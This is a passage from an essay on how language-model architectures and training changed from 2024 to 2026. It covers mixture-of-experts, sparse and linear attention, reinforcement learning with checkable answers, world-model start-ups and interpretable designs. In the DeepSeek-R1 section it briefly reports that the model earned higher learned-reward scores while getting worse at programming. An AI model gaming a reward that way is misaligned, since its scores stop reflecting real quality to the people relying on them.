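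All three conversions started from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the published results do not establish how well the method works on the largest systems. The method also depends on the new layers being similar enough to attention to reuse its parameters. There is no obvious place for those parameters in a spiking network or a set of readable rules. Because conversion keeps the original model's feed-forward layers, it also does little to produce a network that people can read.

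### AI-written code

AI systems can also reduce the cost of the software. An example from ordinary programming is Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which its developers ported in July 2026 using AI-written code. Porting, or rewriting a program for a different language or platform, suits AI well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Developers can run the same tests on both and send failures back to the AI for correction.

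Writing a kernel is similar. A researcher can describe a new operation in a few lines of slow, simple code, and an AI system can then try many fast versions, checking each against the slow one for accuracy and timing it on the chip. This is harder than most ports because a correct kernel may still be slow, but accuracy and speed are both easy to measure. Parts of the serving software can be checked the same way.

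Transformer developers can use the same tools, so cheaper code does not automatically close the gap, but they probably have less to gain. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% of the B200's peak matrix speed, so further optimization could make it at most about 1.4 times as fast without changing its matrix operations. A neglected design may run at a small fraction of the chip's peak speed, and good kernels could make it several times faster.

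Cheaper code has less effect on the cost of proof. A training recipe has no slow, correct version to check it against, and confirming that a setting works at 10^25 operations requires a run of about that size. In the example above, computation accounts for nearly all of the $300 million. AI systems may reduce the number of large runs by choosing better experiments and abandoning bad runs earlier, but even if code cost nothing to write, the price of each run would stay the same.

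## Changes in model architecture from 2024 to 2026

Developers of large open-weight models changed their architectures several times between 2024 and 2026, despite the cost of proving a new design. Most changes replace one of the two layers in a transformer block. Mixture-of-experts layers replace the feed-forward layer, and sparse or linear attention replaces full attention. Diffusion language models mostly keep the network and change how it produces text. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leading closed developers have made the same changes.

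### Mixture-of-experts layers

An ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by the scores. A model can therefore have many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. The attention layers and the training method stay the same.

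*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with 229.9 billion parameters that uses only 9.8 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 256 experts and activates eight. MiniMax also tested whether many small experts work better than fewer large ones. In a model with 17.8 billion parameters, it replaced 32 experts with 128 smaller ones and activated eight at a time instead of two, so the number of active parameters stayed at 2 billion. The score on a mathematics test rose from 19.6 to 24.1, and on a coding test from 29.7 to 32.5. One likely reason is that there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, but only 496 ways to choose two from 32.

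The largest model known to use these layers is K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts.

Mixture-of-experts programs avoid most of the trouble that branching networks have on GPUs by grouping all the tokens bound for the same expert into one matrix. This works well only if the router spreads tokens evenly. An expert that receives many tokens early gets more training, improves faster and then receives even more, rather like a technology in Arthur's model. CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that Moonshot adjusts the experts' scores after every batch to even out the load. Moonshot also copies overloaded experts onto GPUs with spare capacity.

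### Sparse attention

Sparse attention uses a small amount of compute to pick out the earlier tokens that look relevant, then applies ordinary attention only to those. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes the version in MiniMax's M3. A small index, with its own small set of queries and keys, scores all the earlier tokens. The program divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores each block by its best token, and keeps 16 blocks, always including the current one. Each token then attends to at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is.

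Keeping or dropping a block is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so next-token prediction cannot train the index. Lai and colleagues instead train it to match the main layer's attention weights. The model uses full attention for the first few training steps, which gives the index a sensible target before it starts selecting blocks.

With a million tokens of text, this method needs 28.4 times less attention computation per token than full attention. By the formulas in the paper, attending to the selected tokens takes about 1/250 as much computation as full attention. The index, which still compares every token with every earlier one, therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the method's attention computation. The total still grows with the square of the length, but it is much smaller than with full attention.

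Sparse attention retains the queries, keys, values and softmax of the original transformer. The model has to store all its keys and values, because a later token might select any of them. The largest model known to use sparse attention is probably Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which uses it in 24 of its 93 layers.

### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. For each attention head, the memory is a matrix S, and each new token adds the product of its value v and its key k:

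Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The output is Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ is the matrix and qₜ is the query. Computing it takes the same amount of computation for the millionth token as for the tenth, but the matrix adds new values to old ones instead of replacing them. If it holds the number 5 under a key of length 1 and a later token writes 7 under the same key, a query for that key returns their sum, 12.

The delta rule fixes this by storing the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the update as:

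Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ

Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the memory currently returns for the new key, so the bracketed term is the error. For each token, the model computes βₜ, which controls how much of the error it corrects. With β = 1, the query in the example returns 7, and with β = 0.5 it returns 6. The rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, which the model performs as it processes each token.

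Keys that overlap still interfere. If the number 5 is stored under the key (1, 0), and the model then writes 7 under (0.6, 0.8) with β = 1, the second key returns 7, but the first now returns 7.4 instead of 5. K3's keys have 128 entries, so after 128 tokens some keys must overlap. Models therefore also need to forget. Gated DeltaNet, used in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 before each update. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, has a separate number for each of the 128 key entries, so some parts of the memory can last much longer than others.

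Linear attention's fixed-size memory cannot reliably return an exact name or number from hundreds of pages earlier, so most developers build hybrid models. K3, the largest model known to use linear attention, has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers. Based on CodePointer's figures, K3 needs about 28 GB of working memory per request at a million tokens. It would need about 107 GB if every layer used the same compressed type of full attention. Below about 2,900 tokens, the hybrid needs more memory than the full-attention version would, because its fixed-size memories take up space from the start.

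Developers have not yet agreed on a design. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) catalogues 59 releases from 14 model families up to September 2026. It reports that attention designs had become more varied, with more hybrids, and that high-performing open models still had some way of looking up individual tokens. The list is a selection and is not weighted by how much people use each model.

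### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, many at a time. Developers train it by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text, sometimes nearly all of them, and having the model predict what is missing. BERT's training was similar, but its developers hid a fixed share and used the model mainly for tasks other than writing text.

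Diffusion language models generate text by filling in blanks rather than by predicting the next token from left to right. They usually still use a transformer, but without the mask that blocks attention to later tokens. Storing keys and values to speed up generation is therefore harder, because every token's keys and values can change as the blanks around it are filled in. Diffusion models have reached at least 100 billion parameters, the size of Ant Group's LLaDA2.0-flash from 2025. That is large enough to show that the method is practical, but much smaller than K3.

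### MiniMax changes its mind twice

MiniMax's early-2025 model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. In October 2025 the company released M2, which used full attention in every layer. After users asked why it had returned to full attention, MiniMax (2025) published an explanation.

The main reason was quality. During development, the hybrid and smaller versions of it had looked as good as full attention on four standard tests. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. Small tests had missed this weakness, just as they missed a design's strength in the earlier example of two scaling curves. MiniMax devised new tests for the weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but did not know whether it would still match full attention in an even larger model.

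MiniMax also gave practical reasons:

- **Numerical precision.** Linear attention was far more sensitive to rounding than full attention, which made it harder to store the memory in a compact format. MiniMax had met serious precision problems during reinforcement learning with M1, another model from 2025.
- **Prefix caching.** A fixed-size memory makes it harder to reuse work on a shared opening, because it has already mixed in whatever came after the point where two texts diverge.
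- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. If the large model rejects some, a full-attention system can simply delete their keys and values, whereas a fixed-size memory has to return to an earlier state.

MiniMax thought all three practical problems were solvable. It also said that linear attention should in theory need less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but that existing programs were too slow to achieve this saving.

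The M2 report includes figures for a different kind of hybrid, in which some layers use a sliding window that limits attention to the most recent tokens. The first five rows below are from before fine-tuning and the last three from after it.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
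| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation from material in the prompt, first direction | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation from material in the prompt, second direction | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The sliding-window hybrid did about as well on short texts and much worse on long ones. These results are a good reason not to use that hybrid in M2, but the report gives no comparable scores for linear attention. MiniMax had made the sliding-window models by converting a full-attention model partway through training. It found that the patterns a model uses to look things up form early and barely change with later training. A model trained with sliding windows from the start might therefore do better, and MiniMax was surprised that OpenAI's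 open-weight GPT-OSS used them.

By June 2026 MiniMax had moved to sparse attention with M3, which has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Lai and colleagues first tested the method against full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The two versions scored similarly on standard tests, but at a context length of a million tokens the sparse version read a prompt 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax claims that M3 generates text 15 times as fast as M2 at that length, though M2 was built for at most 192,000 tokens.

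Lai and colleagues chose a method based on softmax partly to reuse as much existing hardware and software as possible. They still had to write new kernels, which go through the blocks and gather all the queries that selected each one. Going through the queries one by one and fetching the blocks that each selected would move too much data to keep the matrix units busy. The developers of vLLM, a program for serving models, also had to add support for the new attention and make prefix caching and speculative decoding work with it.

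Switching costs affected MiniMax's choices. Immature software helped push the company back to full attention, and when it left again, it picked an alternative that needed less new software. But it had stayed with full attention for only about eight months.

### Kimi K3

In the month that MiniMax gave up linear attention, Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It was a test of the design that Moonshot used nine months later in K3, a model almost 60 times as large. K3 was competitive with the best closed models. According to CodePointer, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 580 models on its general index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

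Moonshot's small experiments compared forms of linear attention on three artificial tasks: reversing a sequence, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and tracking a stack of items. Kimi Delta Attention matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and on the first two tasks it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Mamba-2, whose memory fades over time but cannot erase a particular entry, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens. Moonshot also reported that Kimi Linear outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe.

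Another developer has since reached a similar result about the two delta-rule methods. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. The team adopted Moonshot's method and its three-to-one ratio. The experiments provide useful independent support, but they compared two kinds of linear attention and did not include full attention.

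The effect of the new attention is harder to isolate at full scale. K3 reaches the same loss as its predecessor, K2, with 2.5 times less training computation, but Moonshot also changed the data, the training recipe, the experts and the connections between layers, so nobody can tell from this figure how much the attention contributed. In a test of web research, K3 scored 91.2 when it regularly condensed its notes and 90.4 when it kept everything, up to a million tokens. K3 evidently handles very long texts, but a version with full attention might have handled them too.

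Moonshot had to write its own kernels, called FlashKDA. Like Mamba-2's method, FlashKDA processes the text in chunks so that it can use the matrix units. Its chunks are 16 tokens long, so a million tokens take 62,500 sequential steps. The method divides by the fraction of the memory that survives each chunk. In Kimi Linear, part of the memory could fade almost to nothing in a single step, which made the quotient too large to store, so some of the work needed a slow special procedure. For K3, Moonshot changed the model so that at least e⁻⁵ of each part, or about 0.7%, survives each token. The divisor is then at least e⁻⁸⁰ over 16 tokens, which the chip's 16-bit format can handle, so the matrix units can do all of this work.

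Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the kernel optimisation late in the model's development. Moonshot has published the FlashKDA code for reading prompts but not for the backward pass, so anyone who wants to train a similar model needs another source for the backward-pass code.

Moonshot also dealt with the practical problems that had worried MiniMax. Its prefix caching saves copies of the memory at intervals and resumes from the latest matching copy. In vLLM the interval is 32,000 tokens, with extra copies at the ends of prompts. SemiAnalysis points out that memory use therefore still grows with the length of the text in practice. *Kimi K3*, a newsletter summary of the technical report, describes a draft model for speculative decoding. Precision still requires extra memory, since vLLM plans for 32-bit memory matrices, which take up twice as much space as 16-bit ones.

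Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the new model keeps all 69 linear-attention layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones, which select up to 2,048 tokens for each query, the same number as in M3. No layer in K3.1 Pro attends to the whole text, although the sparse layers can select any earlier token.

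### Are these still transformers?

Two computer scientists, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would and Rush that it would not. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* records these terms. In November 2026 the wager was still open.

Forecasts differ a lot. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the probability that the proposition would prove true was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a Metaculus question by the users will_aldred and elifland, concerns the same date. The forecast there was 72% in October 2024, 90% in February 2025 and 98% in November 2025, when 19 people had answered the question.

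Manifold's probability is lower than Metaculus's, but it should be at least as high. The Metaculus question is about "transformer models", and Manifold's is about Transformer-like ones, which presumably include every transformer. Traders may be unsure how the organisers will judge the result, and one asked on the page whether hybrids such as Jamba would count. All these forecasts predate K3.

If hybrids count, Frankle is very likely to win. K3 and M3 both have queries, keys and values, alternate attention with feed-forward layers, and use softmax attention in at least some layers. If only models with full attention throughout count, neither qualifies. But K3 was not the best model even when it was released, and the companies ahead of it don't publish their architectures, so under this stricter reading nobody outside those companies could say who had won.

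People disagree about what counts as a transformer. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* calls K3 a mixture-of-experts transformer. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* is a market on designs "meaningfully different from a transformer". Under its rules, mixture-of-experts layers don't qualify, but diffusion models do, even though most of them use a transformer. A significant fusion of a transformer with other components also qualifies, which could describe K3. K3 could therefore count as a departure from the transformer in this market and as Transformer-like in another.

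Mixture-of-experts layers and sparse attention look like repairs, because they do the transformer's original operations more selectively. "Repair" seems too weak a word for K3's linear attention, which changes how the model carries information forward. The 2017 transformer removed recurrence, and K3 brings it back in about three-quarters of its layers, with a forget gate much like an LSTM's. K3 also drops the separate position information that transformers normally add, since the fading memory in these layers already indicates order. But it still depends on softmax attention in its other layers to look up exact tokens, so it does not show that a model could do without softmax attention.

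Of the four commitments, only the commitment to the transformer has clearly loosened, mostly in the attention layers. K3 is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, first with next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning. Diffusion models depart from next-token prediction, but none is known to have approached K3's size. Reliance on scale has, if anything, increased. Moonshot went from about 1 trillion parameters in K2 to 2.8 trillion in K3, and more efficient attention made it easier to train on long texts. Developers also designed the new layers to run as large matrix multiplications on ordinary GPUs, so the layers' success is good evidence that developers can change the attention layer at full scale, but not that they could adopt a design that needs different chips.

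## Changes in training, and research outside the transformer

From late 2024, developers began putting much more computation into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and into letting a model reason at length before it answers. These changes spread quickly because they left the architecture, the chips and the pretrained model in place. A few well-funded companies want to replace more of the recipe, but they have published little that would let outsiders judge their progress.

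### Training on answers that a program can check

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI tested it on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of that year's problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. o1 solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. These methods took about 64 and 1,000 times as much computation per problem as a single attempt. OpenAI also found that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent reasoning.

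Extra attempts help most when something can check them. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in January 2025, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts transformer that DeepSeek had already pretrained. Their experimental model, R1-Zero, had no human-written solutions to imitate. It produced 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer 1 if the result was right and 0 if it was wrong, plus a separate reward for the correct layout. The training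 program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 answers have the correct layout and four are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the group provides no signal.

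During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with voting. Its answers became longer and included more checking and backtracking, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. They also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added readable examples and further rounds of training for the finished model, R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with OpenAI's reported 79.2% for o1.

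### What carried over from the old recipe

R1 appeared about four months after o1. Alibaba's Qwen team had already previewed a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, in 2024, and MiniMax used reinforcement learning to train M1 in 2025.

The change was also cheap for anyone who already had a good pretrained model. Turning V3-Base into R1 took DeepSeek 147,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, which are similar to H100s. At $2 an hour, that would cost $294,000. This excludes earlier experiments and the pretraining of V3-Base, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the 320 trillion operations a second assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 2.9 million GPU hours, so producing R1 added only about 5% to the computation already used.

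DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller transformers from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of which its new models had helped produce. The smaller models became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own.

Reinforcement learning of this kind also makes a pretrained model more valuable. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of its groups of 16 answers will contain at least one right answer to learn from. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 will. A developer with a new architecture therefore has to pretrain a model, or find a substitute for pretraining, before benefiting much from this method.

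### Is this a new paradigm?

There is a reasonable case that it is. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while this kind of reinforcement learning rewards any route to the right answer, including routes people would not have written down. Hard problems with reliable checkers are now a scarce resource, along with text. OpenAI said the limits on scaling the new method differ substantially from those of pretraining. More of the cost also moves from training the model to running it, which increases the value of designs that generate long texts cheaply.

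*o1 A Technical Primer* treats o1 as another example of Sutton's bitter lesson, which concerned search as well as learning. A model like o1 learns to try alternatives within its written reasoning, without a separate search program, and it improves when it gets more computation. This gives developers another thing to scale, so they are as committed to scale as before.

ARC Prize, which runs puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, also asked whether o1 was a new paradigm. o1 scored only modestly on the puzzles, despite its large gains in mathematics and programming. Those scores were a poor guide to how far reasoning models could go. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first version of the test.

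The need for reliable ways to check answers is a more lasting constraint. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct. For helpfulness in general conversation, they used a learned reward model, and found that R1 could earn higher rewards while getting worse at programming. They limited training with this reward model to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

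This changed the training recipe a great deal and everything else only slightly. It is good evidence that developers will quickly adopt a new method that builds on what they have, but much weaker evidence that they would adopt one that made their pretrained models useless.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he accepts that they are useful, especially for writing code, but told Wired that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". His main objections are that they learn from language instead of the physical world and have no lasting memory of what happens to them.

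LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action will have. The Sociable's *World Models* explains that such a system could simulate several courses of action before choosing one. A robot might use it to work out whether a stack of boxes would fall over.

AMI's approach builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. A model that predicts every pixel has to guess how each leaf will move. In JEPA, a network called the encoder turns each stretch of video into a vector, and a second network predicts the next vector from the current one and any action taken:

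error = ‖predictor(encoder(now), action) − encoder(next)‖²

The encoder can ignore the leaves and keep the position of the ball. But an encoder that gave every video the same vector would also reduce the error to zero, so training needs an extra constraint to keep the vectors informative.

LeCun's criticism applies better to pretraining than to the training that now follows it. R1-Zero learned from the results of its own attempts, though at mathematics and programming problems rather than physical tasks. It is an empirical question whether learning from text and checkable problems can provide enough understanding of the physical world, and AMI has yet to show that its own method does better.

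AMI has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would begin with fundamental research and not have a product within months. The News International gave no date for a first model. In September 2026, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, a brief summary of a TechCrunch article, still described AMI as very secretive about its progress.

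AMI rejects next-token prediction and the reliance on text, but JEPA models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. Earlier JEPA models from LeCun's group at Meta used transformers as encoders, so AMI could succeed without ending the commitment to the transformer.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Patel released the interview on 25 November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

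Sutskever argued that pretraining will run out of data, and that making current systems 100 times larger would help but would not transform them. He thought the basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone designing a checkable reward for each step. He accepted that evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement, but thought it could not explain how well they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent.

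Sutskever also argued that testing a new idea does not require the largest amount of computation. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of the time, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever said SSI had enough computation to convince itself and others, because its competitors spend much of theirs on serving customers and many separate projects.

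Both could be right, since finding an idea may take far less computation than proving it. But Sutskever's examples are all designs whose benefits showed up in fairly small experiments. A design that trails its rivals in small tests and overtakes them only at scale would be much harder for SSI to recognise.

SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Sutskever said he had opinions about how to make models generalise better but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders have no result to assess.

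### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once people are using it. Training it further on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutskever thinks continual learning is important because people start work without most of the knowledge they will need and learn it on the job.

*The Post-Transformer Era*, a newsletter article, describes Nested Learning, an attempt by Google researchers to have different parts of a model learn at different speeds. The fastest part learns from each prediction and passes gradients to slower parts, which adjust how the fast part learns. K3's linear attention also updates a memory as it reads, but that memory is specific to one text, whereas Nested Learning is meant to produce lasting knowledge.

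The researchers tested their architecture, HOPE, at about 1.3 billion parameters, less than a two-thousandth of K3's size. According to the newsletter, the model still has no good way to decide what to keep in long-term memory. HOPE is an internal Google project, so it has no funding round to compare with those of AMI and SSI.

### How concentrated research is

Sutskever told Patel that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing. *The Post-Transformer Era* reports that Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, has said the field is in a "local minimum" because it concentrates too much on one architecture. These are informed opinions, but SSI's business depends on Sutskever being right.

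Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure concentration. They sorted AI papers from a large online archive into several hundred topics according to the words in their abstracts. One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, takes every pair of topics, multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and adds up the results:

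diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

If two very different topics, at a distance of 1, each have half the papers, the index is 0.25. If one topic has 90% of the papers, the index falls to 0.09. If each has half but they are closely related, at a distance of 0.2, the index is 0.05.

By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. In samples of equal size, papers involving companies covered a narrower range than other papers. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations and usually found companies narrower, though many estimates were very uncertain. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, so the difference is not simply between companies and universities.

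The study measures the diversity of topics, not designs. If researchers use the same architecture for medical scans and legal documents, the index counts two topics. The field could therefore become more diverse on this measure even as everyone adopted the same architecture. The data also end in August 2020, before ChatGPT and the investment that followed. The newer catalogue by Tan and colleagues compares designs, but only for the attention layers of language models. Neither count measures how much computation goes to ideas outside the dominant approach.

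### Comparing the money

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| AMI Labs, money raised | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs, money raised in a recent round | $1 billion |
| SSI, money raised by November 2025 | $3 billion |
| OpenAI's experiments, a year's spending as Patel cited it in 2025 | $5–6 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, planned for 2026 | $720–740 billion |

World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also works on world models. Together the three start-ups have raised about $5 billion, roughly what OpenAI was reportedly spending on experiments in a single year. That is 0.7% of the $730 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend this year, but this second comparison understates the alternatives, because most of the $730 billion pays for sites and chips that other designs could also use, and much of it serves existing customers.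 The start-ups' total also leaves out research inside large companies, such as Nested Learning, and non-profit work such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI.

These sums are hard to reconcile with strict lock-in, in which nobody will pay for a rival approach. Investors gave AMI a billion dollars before it had a product. If a convincing large-scale test costs roughly $300 million, as assumed earlier, AMI could afford three and SSI ten, provided they spent money on nothing else.

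But LeCun and Sutskever are among the most famous researchers in the field, and an unknown researcher with the same ideas would probably have raised far less. SpAItial, another world-model company, raised $13 million in its first round, according to Financial Express. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to attract investors, so funding under that label may overstate how much work departs from the usual approach.

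A small share of the money doesn't prove lock-in either. Investors who think an alternative has a small chance of working should put only a little into it, even if switching would cost nothing. There would be a better test if one of these companies published a strong result at moderate scale and then needed tens of billions of dollars to compete with the leading laboratories. If investors refused because the missing software and infrastructure made the switch too expensive, that would be evidence of lock-in.

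## Models built to be interpretable, and what they cost

Most interpretability researchers analyse models that others have already trained. This lets developers build the most capable model they can and leave understanding it for later. A few groups instead design models to be interpretable from the start. This changes the model itself, so it may make the model worse or more expensive.

The main obstacle to interpreting a network is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give the example of a neuron that reacts to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022). Their preferred explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores many features as overlapping patterns across several neurons. The overlaps do little harm because only a few features are present in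 any one input. If this is right, superposition makes networks efficient as well as hard to interpret, and a network without it would need more neurons to perform equally well.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people accept such trade-offs too easily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She also objected to the usual remedy of training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box model and serve as its explanation. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten. Even when they agree, they may be using different information.

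Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS found a set of three rules with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

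share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. When data is limited, many models are often about equally accurate. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains at least one that people can read.

The evidence for this comes mostly from structured data, where people have already chosen meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. A token is much less informative, so a language model has to learn nearly all its useful features itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where the same problem arises. For images, she proposes a network whose last layer compares parts of an image with typical parts from the training images, such as the head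 of a blue jay. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on, but the layers that determine which parts count as similar are still those of an ordinary deep network.

The argument about equally good models is also weaker for language. Developers train on trillions of tokens and pay a great deal for small reductions in loss, so fewer models count as nearly as good as the best. Superposition, if it occurs, is a specific reason to expect a trade-off between interpretability and performance. Rudin's evidence therefore does not settle whether interpretable language models have to perform worse, and the attempts to build them are better evidence.

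### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, then at Anthropic, changed one function in the transformer's feed-forward layers:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

This preserves a strong signal in one neuron and weakens a signal spread over many. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out nearly unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

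On its own, the change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team fixed this by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed about as well as ordinary ones, and training slowed by less than 1%.

Elhage and colleagues tested interpretability by looking at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if, within a minute or two, they could find one idea that explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. They examined 60 neurons from each model, so chance could easily account for the nine-percentage-point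 rise in the largest one.

The normalisation step probably also allowed superposition to return. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks it to roughly (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalisation restores (1, −1, 1, −1). Later layers can still use the feature, but anyone inspecting the neurons before normalisation sees only a faint trace of it. The team concluded that SoLU might make some features easier to read by hiding others. Anthropic later became more pessimistic about the test too, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly and several when it responds weakly.

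### Weight-sparse transformers

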